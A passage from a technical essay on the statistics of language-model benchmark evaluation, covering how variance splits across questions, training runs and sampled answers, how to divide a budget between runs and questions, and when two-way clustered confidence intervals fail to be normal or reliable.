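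That is an extreme case, because the models were checkpoints from training. In comparisons of different finished models on MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the answers when the models sampled them at a high temperature (more randomly) and from differences between questions at a low temperature, but the total stayed about the same.

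Wang found that, with one answer per question, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their accuracy. We would expect this if the same questions are hard for both models and their chances of solving each question follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, with most chances near 0 or 1. The average answer noise for each model is then $p(1-p)/2$, which adds up to $p(1-p)$ for the difference. For models with 60% accuracy, the rule gives 0.24, compared with 0.18 in the earlier paired example. The rule is a reasonable starting point for planning when no better data exist.

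Averaging repeated answers can therefore make a comparison of two fixed models far more precise, but it helps much less when comparing recipes. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the gap between two recipes with five runs each has a standard error of at least 0.63 points, no matter how many times the models answer each question.

Answer noise is also much easier to measure than the run part. Repeated answers vary independently from question to question, so every question provides separate evidence about the noise. Wang gives an example with five answers to each of 100 questions, where every answer is a coin flip. Estimating the noise from the individual questions gives about 1/500 of the variance of an estimate that uses only the five total scores. But five training runs with different seeds give only five draws of the run part, however many questions the benchmark has.

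### What more questions can't fix

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that adding data along one dimension while ignoring the others can lower the coverage of confidence intervals. Three judge models, each given five wordings of the instructions, scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. The target was the average result over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because they narrowed around the average for that single combination.

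Using a single training run causes the same problem. The next table uses the variances from the 500-by-5 example to show how often the ordinary 95% interval from one run would contain the recipe's true mean.

| Questions | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 | 93% |
| 500 | ±4.3 | 85% |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 | 65% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 36% |

Some leaderboards leave out the variation between questions instead. Intervals on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that use a computer's command line, count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports a standard deviation of less than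 0.5 points between three reruns of one model. It warns readers not to treat this as a confidence interval, because it leaves out the variation between questions.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived the limits for benchmarks graded by a language model. In the data, nine judges made 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5, covering 42 systems for most question sets. Some judges favor particular systems. With $J$ judges, this interaction adds $\sigma^2_{SJ}/J$ to the variance of a system's average, and adding questions doesn't reduce this term. With one judge and unlimited questions, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the question set, for the gap to be significant. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28.

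Adding a second judge can improve reliability as much as adding many questions. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of questions. The exact limits depend on the choice of judges and were less severe when Anand excluded three that few people would use today. The interaction nearly disappeared when judges chose the better of two answers instead of grading each one, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

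For training runs, $\sigma^2_R$ takes the place of the judge term. With unlimited questions and $M$ independent runs of each recipe, the smallest significant gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_R/M}.$$

If runs differ by 2 points, this is 5.5 points with one run per recipe, 2.5 with five and 1.8 with ten. Even then, a true gap of exactly that size would be significant only half the time. To detect a gap $\Delta$ with 90% probability, a study needs about

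$$M = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma_R}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put their raw standard deviation of 4.4 points into this formula. They would have needed 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

### Dividing a budget between runs and questions

Take a paired comparison between two recipes. Let $c_R$ be the cost of training one pair of runs, and $c_A$ the cost of one pair of answers. If $M$ pairs of runs answer $N$ questions, the total cost is

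$$C = M(c_R + N c_A).$$

Solving for $M$ and substituting it into the two-way variance formula gives the variance as a function of $N$ alone:

$$V(N) = \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{N} + \frac{c_R + N c_A}{C}\left(\sigma^2_R + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{N}\right).$$

All the variances here are those of the differences between recipes. More questions shrink the terms divided by $N$ but leave less money for runs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

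$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{C\sigma^2_Q + c_R\sigma^2_E}{c_A\sigma^2_R}}, \qquad M^* = \frac{C}{c_R + N^* c_A}.$$

The best number of questions rises when training is expensive, and falls when answers are expensive or runs differ a lot.

The earlier comparison used 500 questions and five runs per recipe, with variances of 0.02 for questions, 0.0008 for runs and 0.16 for the remainder. Suppose each run costs \$1,000 to train and each answer costs \$0.50. The ten runs and 5,000 answers then cost \$12,500. The table shows the best way to spend that amount at various prices, using whole numbers of runs.

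| Cost of a run | Cost of an answer | Runs per recipe | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$0.50 | 4 | 1,125 | 1.59 |
| \$1,000 | \$0.01 | 6 | 4,166 | 1.20 |
| \$100 | \$0.50 | 16 | 581 | 1.01 |
| \$100 | \$5.00 | 6 | 188 | 1.95 |

At the original prices, the best plan barely improves on the original 1.62 points. Five runs may be better than four, because an interval estimated from four runs needs a larger multiplier. If training becomes ten times cheaper, nearly all the savings should go into more runs.

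The formula assumes that more questions are available. If the benchmark in the second row has only 500, the team can still afford six runs per recipe, for a standard error of 1.51. The money left over would pay for eight answers per question, which would lower the standard error to 1.34 if the remainder part of the variance were all answer noise. Repeating questions is a poor use of money while unused ones remain. In Messing's tests on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added new questions first and then new prompt wordings.

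### Estimating the variances in advance

A team must know the variances to use these formulas. Earlier results may be enough to estimate the variance between questions. Qiu tested this in November 2026 by using part of the data to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow when a benchmark of fixed size drew its problems from fewer sources.

Based on pilot data from 15 of the original questions behind GSM-Symbolic's templates, the predicted standard deviation for 100 problems from ten templates was 3.49 times that for 100 problems from separate templates. The ratio measured on the other questions was 3.52. These are medians over 20 random splits, and single predictions were off by as much as 16%. With only six original questions in the pilot, errors ranged from about −38% to +20%.

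A team can use such predictions to choose the number of templates. If it wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems, it needs about 50 templates, because Qiu's method predicts 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50 and 6.4 with 20. Adding problems to the same templates hardly helps; going from five to ten per template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

The pilot took 2,560 model answers and a full evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot is worthwhile only if a team reuses its estimates. On SWE-bench Verified, a pilot needs no new model answers because the results of earlier systems are public. Data from three earlier systems predicted the effect of using only two code repositories with a median error of 1%, and usually to within 13%. But the prediction is for a typical system, and individual systems differed considerably.

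Pilot data can also correct an interval afterwards. With ten templates, widening the ordinary interval using the pilot's estimate gave 93% coverage, compared with 85% from resampling templates. The correction failed, with only 76% coverage, for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

A small pilot estimates the variance between runs much less precisely. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, so for the 4.4 points estimated in the Greek experiment it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With five runs, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. These intervals assume that run scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful if runs occasionally fail.

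Pooling runs from several recipes helps estimate the run-to-run standard deviation if the recipes' runs vary by similar amounts. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* pools repeated runs for five of its 54 tokenizers. Three runs of each of five recipes would estimate a common standard deviation about as well as ten or eleven runs of one recipe. Teams can also measure the variation on small models, as *ReScraper* did to save money, but larger models may vary more or less.

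A rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs is enough for planning. In the third row of the budget table, a team that thought it was half its true size would train nine runs per recipe instead of 16, and a team that thought it was twice its true size would train 25. Either mistake would raise the standard error only from 1.01 to 1.10 points. Error bars need a more accurate estimate. With 16 runs per recipe, using the halved figure would give a standard error of 0.80 points instead of 1.01.

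## How an average over a grid can fail to be normally distributed

The usual 95% interval works only if the average is roughly normally distributed. The central limit theorem guarantees this for many independent scores, but not for a large grid. Menzel (2021), in *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, showed that the average over a two-way grid can stay clearly non-normal no matter how many questions and runs the grid has. The two-way standard error also becomes unreliable in these grids, which harms the interval far more than the non-normality does.

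### Interaction and answer noise average out differently

Splitting the remainder into interaction $I_{ij}$ and answer noise $A_{ij}$ gives

$$\bar{Y} - \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j R_j + \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} I_{ij} + \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}.$$

The question parts are independent draws, as are the run parts, so the central limit theorem applies to both averages. It also applies to the average of the answer noise, because the noise is independent across cells for a given set of questions and runs. This reasoning does not extend to the interaction terms, because each depends only on its cell's question and run. A grid of 1,000 questions and 100 runs has 100,000 interaction terms, but they come from only 1,100 independent draws.

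Menzel writes the interaction as a sum of patterns:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_k c_k\,\phi_k(i)\,\psi_k(j).$$

For example, one pattern might be that some runs do relatively better on algebra and others on geometry. The sign of $\phi_k(i)$ then shows whether question $i$ is closer to algebra or geometry, and the sign of $\psi_k(j)$ shows which subject run $j$ does relatively better on. Their sizes show how strongly, and $c_k$ is the strength of the pattern overall. Both $\phi_k$ and $\psi_k$ have mean zero. Averaged over the grid, each pattern contributes $c_k\bar{\phi}_k\bar{\psi}_k$, which contains a product of two averages. In a large grid, each average is close to normally distributed, but their product is not.

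For most grids, the average is approximately normally distributed because the interaction averages out much faster than the question and run parts. The average can fail to be normal in or near the degenerate case, where the question and run parts are both zero and only the remainder varies.

### A true-or-false test that no run has learned

Suppose a benchmark consists of statements to label true or false, and half of all such statements are true. A weak training recipe teaches the model nothing about which are true. Depending on its seed, each run answers "true" to everything or "false" to everything, with equal probability.

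Let $a_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and −1 if it is false, and let $b_j$ be 1 if run $j$ always answers "true" and −1 if it always answers "false". The score is then

$$Y_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i b_j.$$

The expected score is 50% for every statement over runs and for every run over statements, so the question part and the run part are both zero. There is no answer noise, so all the variance, $\sigma^2_E = 1/4$, is interaction.

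Any two scores in this grid are uncorrelated, even if they share a statement or a run. The variance formula still holds, and the standard deviation of the average is exactly $0.5/\sqrt{NM}$. But the scores are far from independent. In any two rows and two columns, three of the four scores determine the last one. Dividing the error of the average by its standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\bar{Y} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{0.5/\sqrt{NM}} = \big(\sqrt{N}\,\bar{a}\big)\big(\sqrt{M}\,\bar{b}\big) \to Z_1 Z_2,$$

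where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. $Z_1$ measures how far the benchmark happens to lean towards true statements, and $Z_2$ how far the runs happen to lean towards answering "true".

The product $Z_1Z_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal variable, but it is more often very close to zero or very far from it. It falls within 0.1 of zero 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a normal variable, and beyond 3 in either direction 2% of the time, compared with 0.3%. Adding more data doesn't change this shape. Clustering in only one dimension can't cause this problem, because the cluster totals are independent and the central limit theorem applies to them.

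### Why the usual interval has about 60% coverage

The odd shape alone would reduce coverage only slightly. If we knew the true standard error, the interval of ±1.96 standard errors would still have 93.5% coverage. In practice we have to estimate the standard error, and the two-way formula estimates it badly here.

The deviation of a score from the overall average is $e_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_ib_j - \bar{a}\bar{b})$, so the deviations for statement $i$ add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}M\bar{b}(a_i - \bar{a})$. Squaring these totals gives the variance clustered by question, and the same steps give the variance clustered by run. After dividing each of the three variances by the true variance of the average, we get:

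$$\text{by question:}\quad \big(\sqrt{M}\,\bar{b}\big)^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(a_i-\bar{a})^2 \to Z_2^2,$$

$$\text{by run:}\quad \big(\sqrt{N}\,\bar{a}\big)^2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_j(b_j-\bar{b})^2 \to Z_1^2,$$

$$\text{by cell:}\quad 1-\bar{a}^2\bar{b}^2 \to 1.$$

Relative to the truth, the two-way estimate therefore tends to

$$Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 - 1,$$

when it should tend to 1. Its expected value is 1, so it is right on average, but it doesn't settle down as the grid grows. In statistical terms, as Menzel (2021) puts it in the *Supplement* to the paper, the estimator is unbiased but inconsistent. All the question totals contain the same factor $\bar{b}$, so adding questions provides no further evidence about how large $\bar{b}$ typically is. Estimating the variance from mean squares doesn't help, because that version has the same limit.

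The sum $Z_1^2 + Z_2^2$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 2. The probability that the variance estimate is negative is therefore

$$P(Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 < 1) = 1 - e^{-1/2} \approx 0.39.$$

Software that replaces a negative variance estimate with zero reports an interval of zero length, which almost always misses the true value. The estimate is positive only about 61% of the time, so coverage can't be much higher than that. When the estimate is positive, the interval contains the true value about 98% of the time, so overall coverage in a very large grid is 59.6%.

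For example, suppose that 510 of 1,000 statements are true, and that 53 of 100 runs always answer "true" while the other 47 always answer "false". The average accuracy is 50.06%. The variance estimate is about 0.36 + 0.40 − 1 = −0.24 times the true variance. The software reports 50.06% with no uncertainty, although the true accuracy is 50% and the true standard error is 0.16 points.

### Simulated coverage in four kinds of grid

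Hounyo and colleagues simulated the usual interval in four designs, repeating each design 10,000 times. They used equal numbers of rows and columns and set negative variance estimates to zero.

| Design | Score in each cell | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | Noise only | 92.3% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| Additive effects | Row effect + column effect | 94.1% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
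| Product | Row effect × column effect | 61.9% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| Product with a small shift | Row effect × (column effect + $1/\sqrt{N}$) | 74.1% | 73.1% | 72.8% |

The additive design resembles an ordinary benchmark, in which questions vary in difficulty and runs vary in quality. The interval works well for this design even with 25 questions and 25 runs.

The design with independent scores is also degenerate. Its questions are equally difficult and its runs are equally good, so scores vary only because of answer noise. The three variances all settle near the true value, so the formula works. A degenerate grid therefore causes a lasting problem only if it also has interaction.

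The product design replaces the values 1 and −1 in the true-or-false test with normally distributed effects. Its coverage falls towards the theoretical 59.6% as the grid grows, so the interval was slightly less reliable with 16 times as much data.

The small shift gives the rows a weak effect of their own, so the grid is nearly but not fully degenerate. This effect contributes exactly as much to the variance of the average as the interaction does. By the same derivation as before, the variance estimate is negative in about 27% of large grids, so coverage can't rise much above 73%. The usual interval can therefore be unreliable even when the data contain some real clustering.

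### Answer noise and multiple patterns soften the problem

Real models rarely give one answer to everything. Menzel (2016), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, an earlier version of the paper, adds independent noise to the product. The average, multiplied by $\sqrt{NM}$, then tends to

$$\sigma_I Z_1Z_2 + \sigma_A Z_3,$$

where $Z_3$ is another independent standard normal variable. On the same scale, the variance estimate tends to $\sigma^2_I(Z_1^2 + Z_2^2 - 1) + \sigma^2_A$. In a large grid this can't be negative if there is at least as much answer noise as interaction. In the true-or-false test, that is the case if each run gives its favorite answer no more than about 85% of the time.

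The earlier grid had twice as much answer noise as interaction ($\sigma^2_I = 0.03$ and $\sigma^2_A = 0.06$), and its coverage would be about 94% even if the question and run parts were zero. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise that keeps coverage this high. With eight answers per cell, the noise variance falls to a quarter of the interaction variance, and the variance estimate is below zero 31% of the time. Greedy decoding removes the noise entirely. Both practices make the average more precise, but in a degenerate grid they also make its error bar less reliable.

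It also helps if the interaction consists of many patterns instead of one. With independent patterns of equal strength and no answer noise, the probability of a negative estimate is 39% for one pattern, 26% for two and 3% for ten. If the test had four answer options and each run chose one particular letter more often than the others, this would amount to three patterns, and the probability would be 19%.

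### How close benchmark grids come to this case

A single recipe's average is usually far from degenerate, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. In the 500-by-5 example, the remainder contributes only 7% of the variance of the average. Its share rises to 24% in the paired comparison of two recipes, where most of the differences in difficulty cancel.

The risk of a non-normal average is greatest when a team tests a change that has no effect. The old and new recipes then have the same expected score on every question, so the question part of the difference is exactly zero. If the runs are also equally good, the grid of differences is degenerate. The runs of Jordan's image classifiers were almost equally good after long training, so comparing two batches of them would give a nearly degenerate grid with no answer noise.

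The same experiment suggests that the average over this grid would still be fairly safe from non-normality. The runs that did best on half of the test images were barely better than average on the other half, which points to many weak patterns. If a single pattern had dominated, those runs would have done much better or much worse than average on the other half.

Language models can have stronger habits. In the Greek reasoning experiment, changing only the seed made a model label many true statements "unknown". A habit like this lowers scores on one class of questions and may raise them on another, as in the true-or-false test. In the Greek experiment, the habit also changed the overall score by several points, so the grid had a substantial run part and was not degenerate. The pure product is an extreme case, but models that score near chance on multiple-choice questions could come close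 to it.

### Two recipes that no test can tell apart

Menzel proved that no method can reliably determine from the data, for every grid, which kind of grid we have and therefore which distribution to use. The small-shift example shows why.

In the true-or-false test with 100 runs, suppose a run has a 50% chance of always answering "true" under recipe A and a 55% chance under recipe B. Both recipes have a true accuracy of 50%, because half of all statements are true. For $M$ runs in general, let recipe B's chance be $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$, which raises the mean of $b_j$ from 0 to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

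1. **The averages have different distributions.** On the scale used before, recipe A's average tends to $Z_1Z_2$ and recipe B's to $Z_1(Z_2 + 1)$, which has twice the variance. With 1,000 statements, the standard error is 0.16 points for recipe A and 0.22 for recipe B. The shapes also differ, so rescaling one distribution doesn't produce the other.

2. **The data can't reliably distinguish the recipes.** Only the runs' habits provide any evidence. We expect 50 of the 100 runs to answer "true" under recipe A and 55 under recipe B, but the standard deviation of this number is 5. A test that wrongly rejects recipe A 5% of the time would detect recipe B only 26% of the time. More statements don't help, since we can already see each run's habit. More runs don't help either, because the relevant difference shrinks as the number of runs grows.

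3. **A method that always found the right distribution would be a reliable test.** Suppose that in large grids its estimate was almost always close to the truth, whichever recipe produced the data. We could then identify the recipe by checking which of the two distributions the estimate was closer to. Since no reliable test exists, no such method can exist.

Recipe B changes with the number of runs, but for every grid size there is a pair of recipes that we can't tell apart from the data and that need different error bars. With 10,000 runs, we could easily tell 55% from 50%, but not 50.5% from 50%, and in a grid of that size the smaller difference would have the same relative effect on the standard error. With five runs, the equivalent of recipe B has a 72% chance of answering "true".

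### What the result rules out

A statistical method works uniformly if a single sample size is enough for every process under consideration. This is a stricter requirement than working for each fixed process given enough data. Menzel's result shows that no method can uniformly estimate the distribution of the full-grid average if both kinds of process are possible. This applies to bootstraps, formulas and any method not yet invented. Methods that work for each fixed process do exist, and Menzel's own bootstrap is one, but no one can say in advance how much data they need.

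Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering with Serially and Spatially Dependent Common Effects*, identify more precisely when the impossibility arises. They classify large grids by how $M\sigma^2_Q$ and $N\sigma^2_R$ compare with the variance of the remainder, and by whether interaction matters.

| Question and run parts | Interaction | Distribution of the average |
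|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Any | Normal |
| Negligible | Negligible | Normal |
| Negligible | Matters | Not normal |
| Comparable to the remainder | Negligible | Normal |
| Comparable to the remainder | Matters | Not normal, and impossible to estimate uniformly |

The last row is the only one that no method can handle. Recipe B belongs there, while recipe A belongs in the row where the question and run parts are negligible but interaction matters. Hounyo and Lin show that an analyst with a large grid can tell whether the average is normal, but that no procedure can uniformly separate the two non-normal cases. They also show that the only obstacle is not knowing $\sigma^2_Q$ and $\sigma^2_R$, since an analyst who knew both variances could estimate the distribution uniformly in all five cases.

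Their results are less encouraging for regressions, where uniform estimation can fail even when no coefficient on its own is in the last row. This can happen when the parts of the regression behind different coefficients vary on very different scales. An average has only one scale, so this problem doesn't arise.

The practical importance of the last row is debatable. Menzel calls this case "non-generic" because the expected scores must vary from cell to cell while their row and column averages stay almost constant. Hounyo and Lin point out that interactions without strong row or column effects can occur naturally in economics, for instance when firms respond differently to the same shock. For benchmarks, the two conditions are most likely to occur together when teams compare nearly equivalent recipes, which is also when they most need a reliable error bar.

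Intervals that are deliberately too wide can still have at least 95% coverage in every case. But Hounyo and Lin prove that a method with exactly the right coverage in the other four cases can't also be uniformly conservative in the last one.

The result also does not rule out exact intervals for the true mean. The proof concerns only the distribution of the average over the full grid, so a draft of Menzel's paper went too far in concluding that any inference procedure must be conservative to be uniformly valid. Hounyo and colleagues estimate the same mean from selected cells and obtain an interval whose coverage approaches 95% uniformly, under limits on how extreme the scores can be. The tradeoff is a wider interval when the grid is degenerate.

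## When the normal approximation can be trusted

The average over a large grid is clearly non-normal only if three conditions all hold: the question and run parts are small, the interaction is not negligible relative to answer noise, and a few patterns account for most of the interaction. If any one of these conditions fails, the usual interval is sound.

### A question or run part that doesn't vanish

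In a large grid, the averages of the question and run parts are close to normal. If they account for nearly all the variance, the shape of the remainder's distribution hardly matters. Davezies and colleagues proved the corresponding central limit theorem. It requires the numbers of questions and runs both to grow, but one may grow much faster than the other, as in a benchmark with thousands of questions and far fewer runs.

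The parts must be large relative to the interaction's contribution to the average, not just above zero. In the small-shift example, where the parts and the interaction contribute equally, the variance estimate is negative in 27% of large grids. By the same calculation, it would be negative in 12% if the interaction's share fell to a quarter, and in 0.2% if it fell to 7%, the remainder's share in the 500-by-5 example.

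The normal approximation can fail on long, narrow grids. Hounyo and colleagues construct a grid in which the longer dimension is the square of the shorter one. The shorter dimension's components supply almost all the variance, but their average tends to a Poisson distribution rather than a normal one because a few rare, extreme clusters dominate it. A training recipe whose runs occasionally fail could behave this way.

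These results also assume that questions are interchangeable draws, and that runs are too. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives conditions under which the theorem holds without this assumption, which helps when curators deliberately mix different kinds of questions. The theorem still requires scores that share neither a question nor a run to be independent. Columns ordered in time can violate this requirement, as Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki (2022) show for company data in *Standard Errors for Two-Way Clustering with Serially Correlated Time Effects*. Successive checkpoints of one training run violate it too, because a model that is unusually good at one checkpoint is probably still unusually good at the next.

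### Answer noise that outweighs the interaction

As the product example with added noise showed, enough answer noise brings the average close to normal and keeps the variance estimate positive.

Noise usually dominates when successes are rare. *Sparse network asymptotics for logistic regression* (2020) studies consumers who choose among many products and buy very few of them. The variance from individual consumer-product cells is normally negligible in a large grid, but here it remains as important as the variance from consumers and products, and the estimates are still asymptotically normal.

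The same arithmetic applies to a very hard benchmark, where successes are rare, and to a very easy one, where failures are rare. Suppose models solve 1% of problems on average, and the chance of success varies between run-question pairs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The interaction variance is then at most 0.0001, while the answer noise is about 0.0098, nearly 100 times as large.

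This argument works only if the chance of success is low in every cell. If a few runs always solve certain problems and the other runs never do, successes can be rare overall without any answer noise.

### An interaction made of many patterns

Chiang and Sasaki (2023), in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors*, ask whether non-normality threatens the thousands of economics papers that use the method. They argue that it rarely does, because most interactions combine many patterns, which they call factors. Their basic model is

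$$Y_{ij} = \mu + Q_i + R_j + \sum_{k=1}^{J}\lambda_k\,\phi_k(i)\,\psi_k(j) + A_{ij},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, written $c_k$ earlier. Even if the question and run parts are zero and there is no answer noise, the average tends to a normal distribution when

$$\rho_4 = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k^4}{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k^2\right)^2}$$

tends to zero, under some further conditions on extreme values. With $J$ patterns of equal strength, the numerator is $J\lambda^4$ and the denominator is $J^2\lambda^4$, so the ratio is $1/J$.

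We can see why this ratio matters by returning to the products of normal variables. In a large degenerate grid without noise, $\sqrt{NM}$ times the error of the average tends to

$$\sum_k \lambda_k Z_k W_k,$$

where all the $Z_k$ and $W_k$ are independent standard normal variables. The excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is zero for a normal variable and 6 for one such product. For the whole sum it is $6\rho_4$. The two-way variance estimate, divided by the true variance, tends to

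$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k^2\,(Z_k^2 + W_k^2 - 1)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

which has mean 1 and standard deviation $2\sqrt{\rho_4}$. So the same ratio controls both the shape of the average and the reliability of its error bar. The table gives the results for equal patterns in a very large grid.

| Patterns | $\rho_4$ | SD of variance estimate (truth = 1) | Estimate negative | Coverage of 95% interval |
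|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 39% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 26% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 11% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 3% | 91% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0% | 95% |

Chiang and Sasaki tested their theory on simulated 50-by-50 grids, with 10,000 draws for each setting and between 1 and 100 factors. Each score was

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}(\alpha_{ik}-\delta)(\gamma_{jk}-\delta) + \phi\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

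where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are standard normal. The shift $\delta$ creates row and column parts, and $\phi$ sets the amount of noise. Coverage was well below 95% when both $\delta$ and the number of factors were small. It was close to 95% with 50 or 100 factors, or with $\delta$ at 0.5 or more.

Chiang and Sasaki turn these results into a decision tree. A researcher willing to assume that the row or column part doesn't vanish, or that successes or failures are very rare, can use the two-way standard error. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask whether the process involves only very few factors. If it involves more, the two-way standard error is still fine. Chiang and Sasaki expect this of most economic data, since people differ in many kinds of ability, health and culture.

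### Is failure really rare?

The simulations support the theory, but several of them change more than the number of factors. Because the sum is divided by $J$, the interaction variance is $1/J$ and shrinks as factors are added. With $\phi = 0.5$ and 50 factors, the noise variance is 0.25 and the interaction variance is only 0.02, so the noise alone would make the interval accurate. With $\delta = 0.5$, the row and column parts contribute 25 times as much to the variance of the average as the interaction does. Coverage also improved when $\delta$ and $\phi$ were both zero, and only those settings isolate the effect of adding factors.

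Answer noise makes the method safe only when it is large relative to the interaction, as the earlier calculations showed. In Chiang and Sasaki's summary table, any amount of noise is enough, but their own simulations contradict this. With one factor, no shift and $\phi = 0.5$, the noise variance is a quarter of the interaction variance and the interval clearly fails.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory lets the number of factors grow with the grid, but for a given recipe the strengths $\lambda_k$ are fixed, so collecting more data doesn't reduce $\rho_4$. The theorem is best read as a statement that the approximation is good if $\rho_4$ is already small. The number of factors can also be misleading. If one factor supplies half the interaction variance and 100 weak ones share the rest equally, $\rho_4$ is about 0.25, nearly the same as for four equal factors.

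The proof also assumes that both dimensions grow at the same rate. Chiang and Sasaki say that more complicated conditions could replace this assumption, but a benchmark with 5,000 questions and five runs has a very different shape from a 50-by-50 grid. Having many patterns helps less when there are only five runs. In a degenerate grid with very many weak patterns and thousands of questions, the variance estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the true variance, because it relies on five run averages. A large square grid with eight equal patterns would have an equally unstable estimate.

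A team can establish from its data that the question part of the variance is far larger than the interaction part, but can't reliably distinguish a question part of comparable size from none at all. Menzel shows that when there is interaction, the error in estimating $\sigma^2_Q$ is of order $\sigma^2_I/M$, however many questions the benchmark has. Dividing by $N$ gives an error of order $\sigma^2_I/NM$ in the question part, the same order as the interaction's entire contribution to the variance of the average.

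Chiang and Sasaki's conclusion seems right for most averages of raw benchmark scores, mainly because questions differ widely in difficulty. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions from MMLU. For each marketing question, more than half the models gave the right answer, while for most high school mathematics questions fewer than half did. Differences like these give the grid a large question part, whatever form the interaction takes, but they mostly disappear when we subtract one recipe's scores from another's.

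### Comparing two equally good recipes

A change to a recipe can have no average effect and still affect some questions differently from others. For example, if new training data help with algebra and hurt geometry equally, the difference between recipes has a question part. If the change has no effect on any question, there is no question part, and only the run part or the remainder can keep the average normal.

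This example uses the earlier comparison of two recipes, with five runs each and 500 questions, but sets the question variance of the difference to zero. The run variance of the difference is still 0.0008, and the remainder variance is still 0.16. The table shows how much of the variance of the gap comes from the run part.

| Questions | Independent seeds | Shared seeds, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
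| 500 | 71% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 71% |

Adding questions shrinks the remainder and leaves the run part alone, which moves the comparison away from the degenerate case. Sharing seeds does the opposite. It makes the comparison more precise by canceling run-to-run variation, but the variation it cancels is what would have kept the average close to normal. (Even when the run part dominates, an average of five run differences is normal only if the differences themselves are roughly normal.)

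When two recipes already have almost no run part, like Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, whether the interval works depends on the form of the remainder. Subtracting one recipe's results from the other's doesn't break up a dominant pattern in the remainder. If runs of both recipes tend to favor either "true" or "false", the differences contain the same pattern with twice the variance.

### How many patterns are there in benchmark scores?

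Studies of many models usually find a few factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) considered one to 12 skill dimensions and selected four. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an early study by Burnell and colleagues identified three factors, while Ilić and Gignac later found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks across 591 models.

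The small number of factors found in these studies is less worrying than it might seem, because the scores they analyze still contain the models' overall ability. A factor that raises every score equally belongs to the run part (here, the model part), which helps the normal approximation. Only what remains after removing overall difficulty and overall ability counts as interaction. Ten benchmark averages also can't reveal patterns that affect particular questions within a benchmark.

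*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) comes closer to what we need, because it fits factors to 5,055 models' answers to 858 individual questions. One of its three factors mainly reflects resistance to common misconceptions. The paper uses three because the results were stable and easy to interpret, so many weaker patterns could remain.

Xie and colleagues found that models ranked nearly the same in most MMLU subjects, with clear exceptions in mathematics and a few other fields. General ability can itself create an interaction. In the study's fitted statistical model, about 20% of the questions gave no useful information about ability. On average, models with higher general ability did slightly worse on these questions and better on the rest. A stronger model's advantage therefore varies by question, which leaves a pattern in the remainder.

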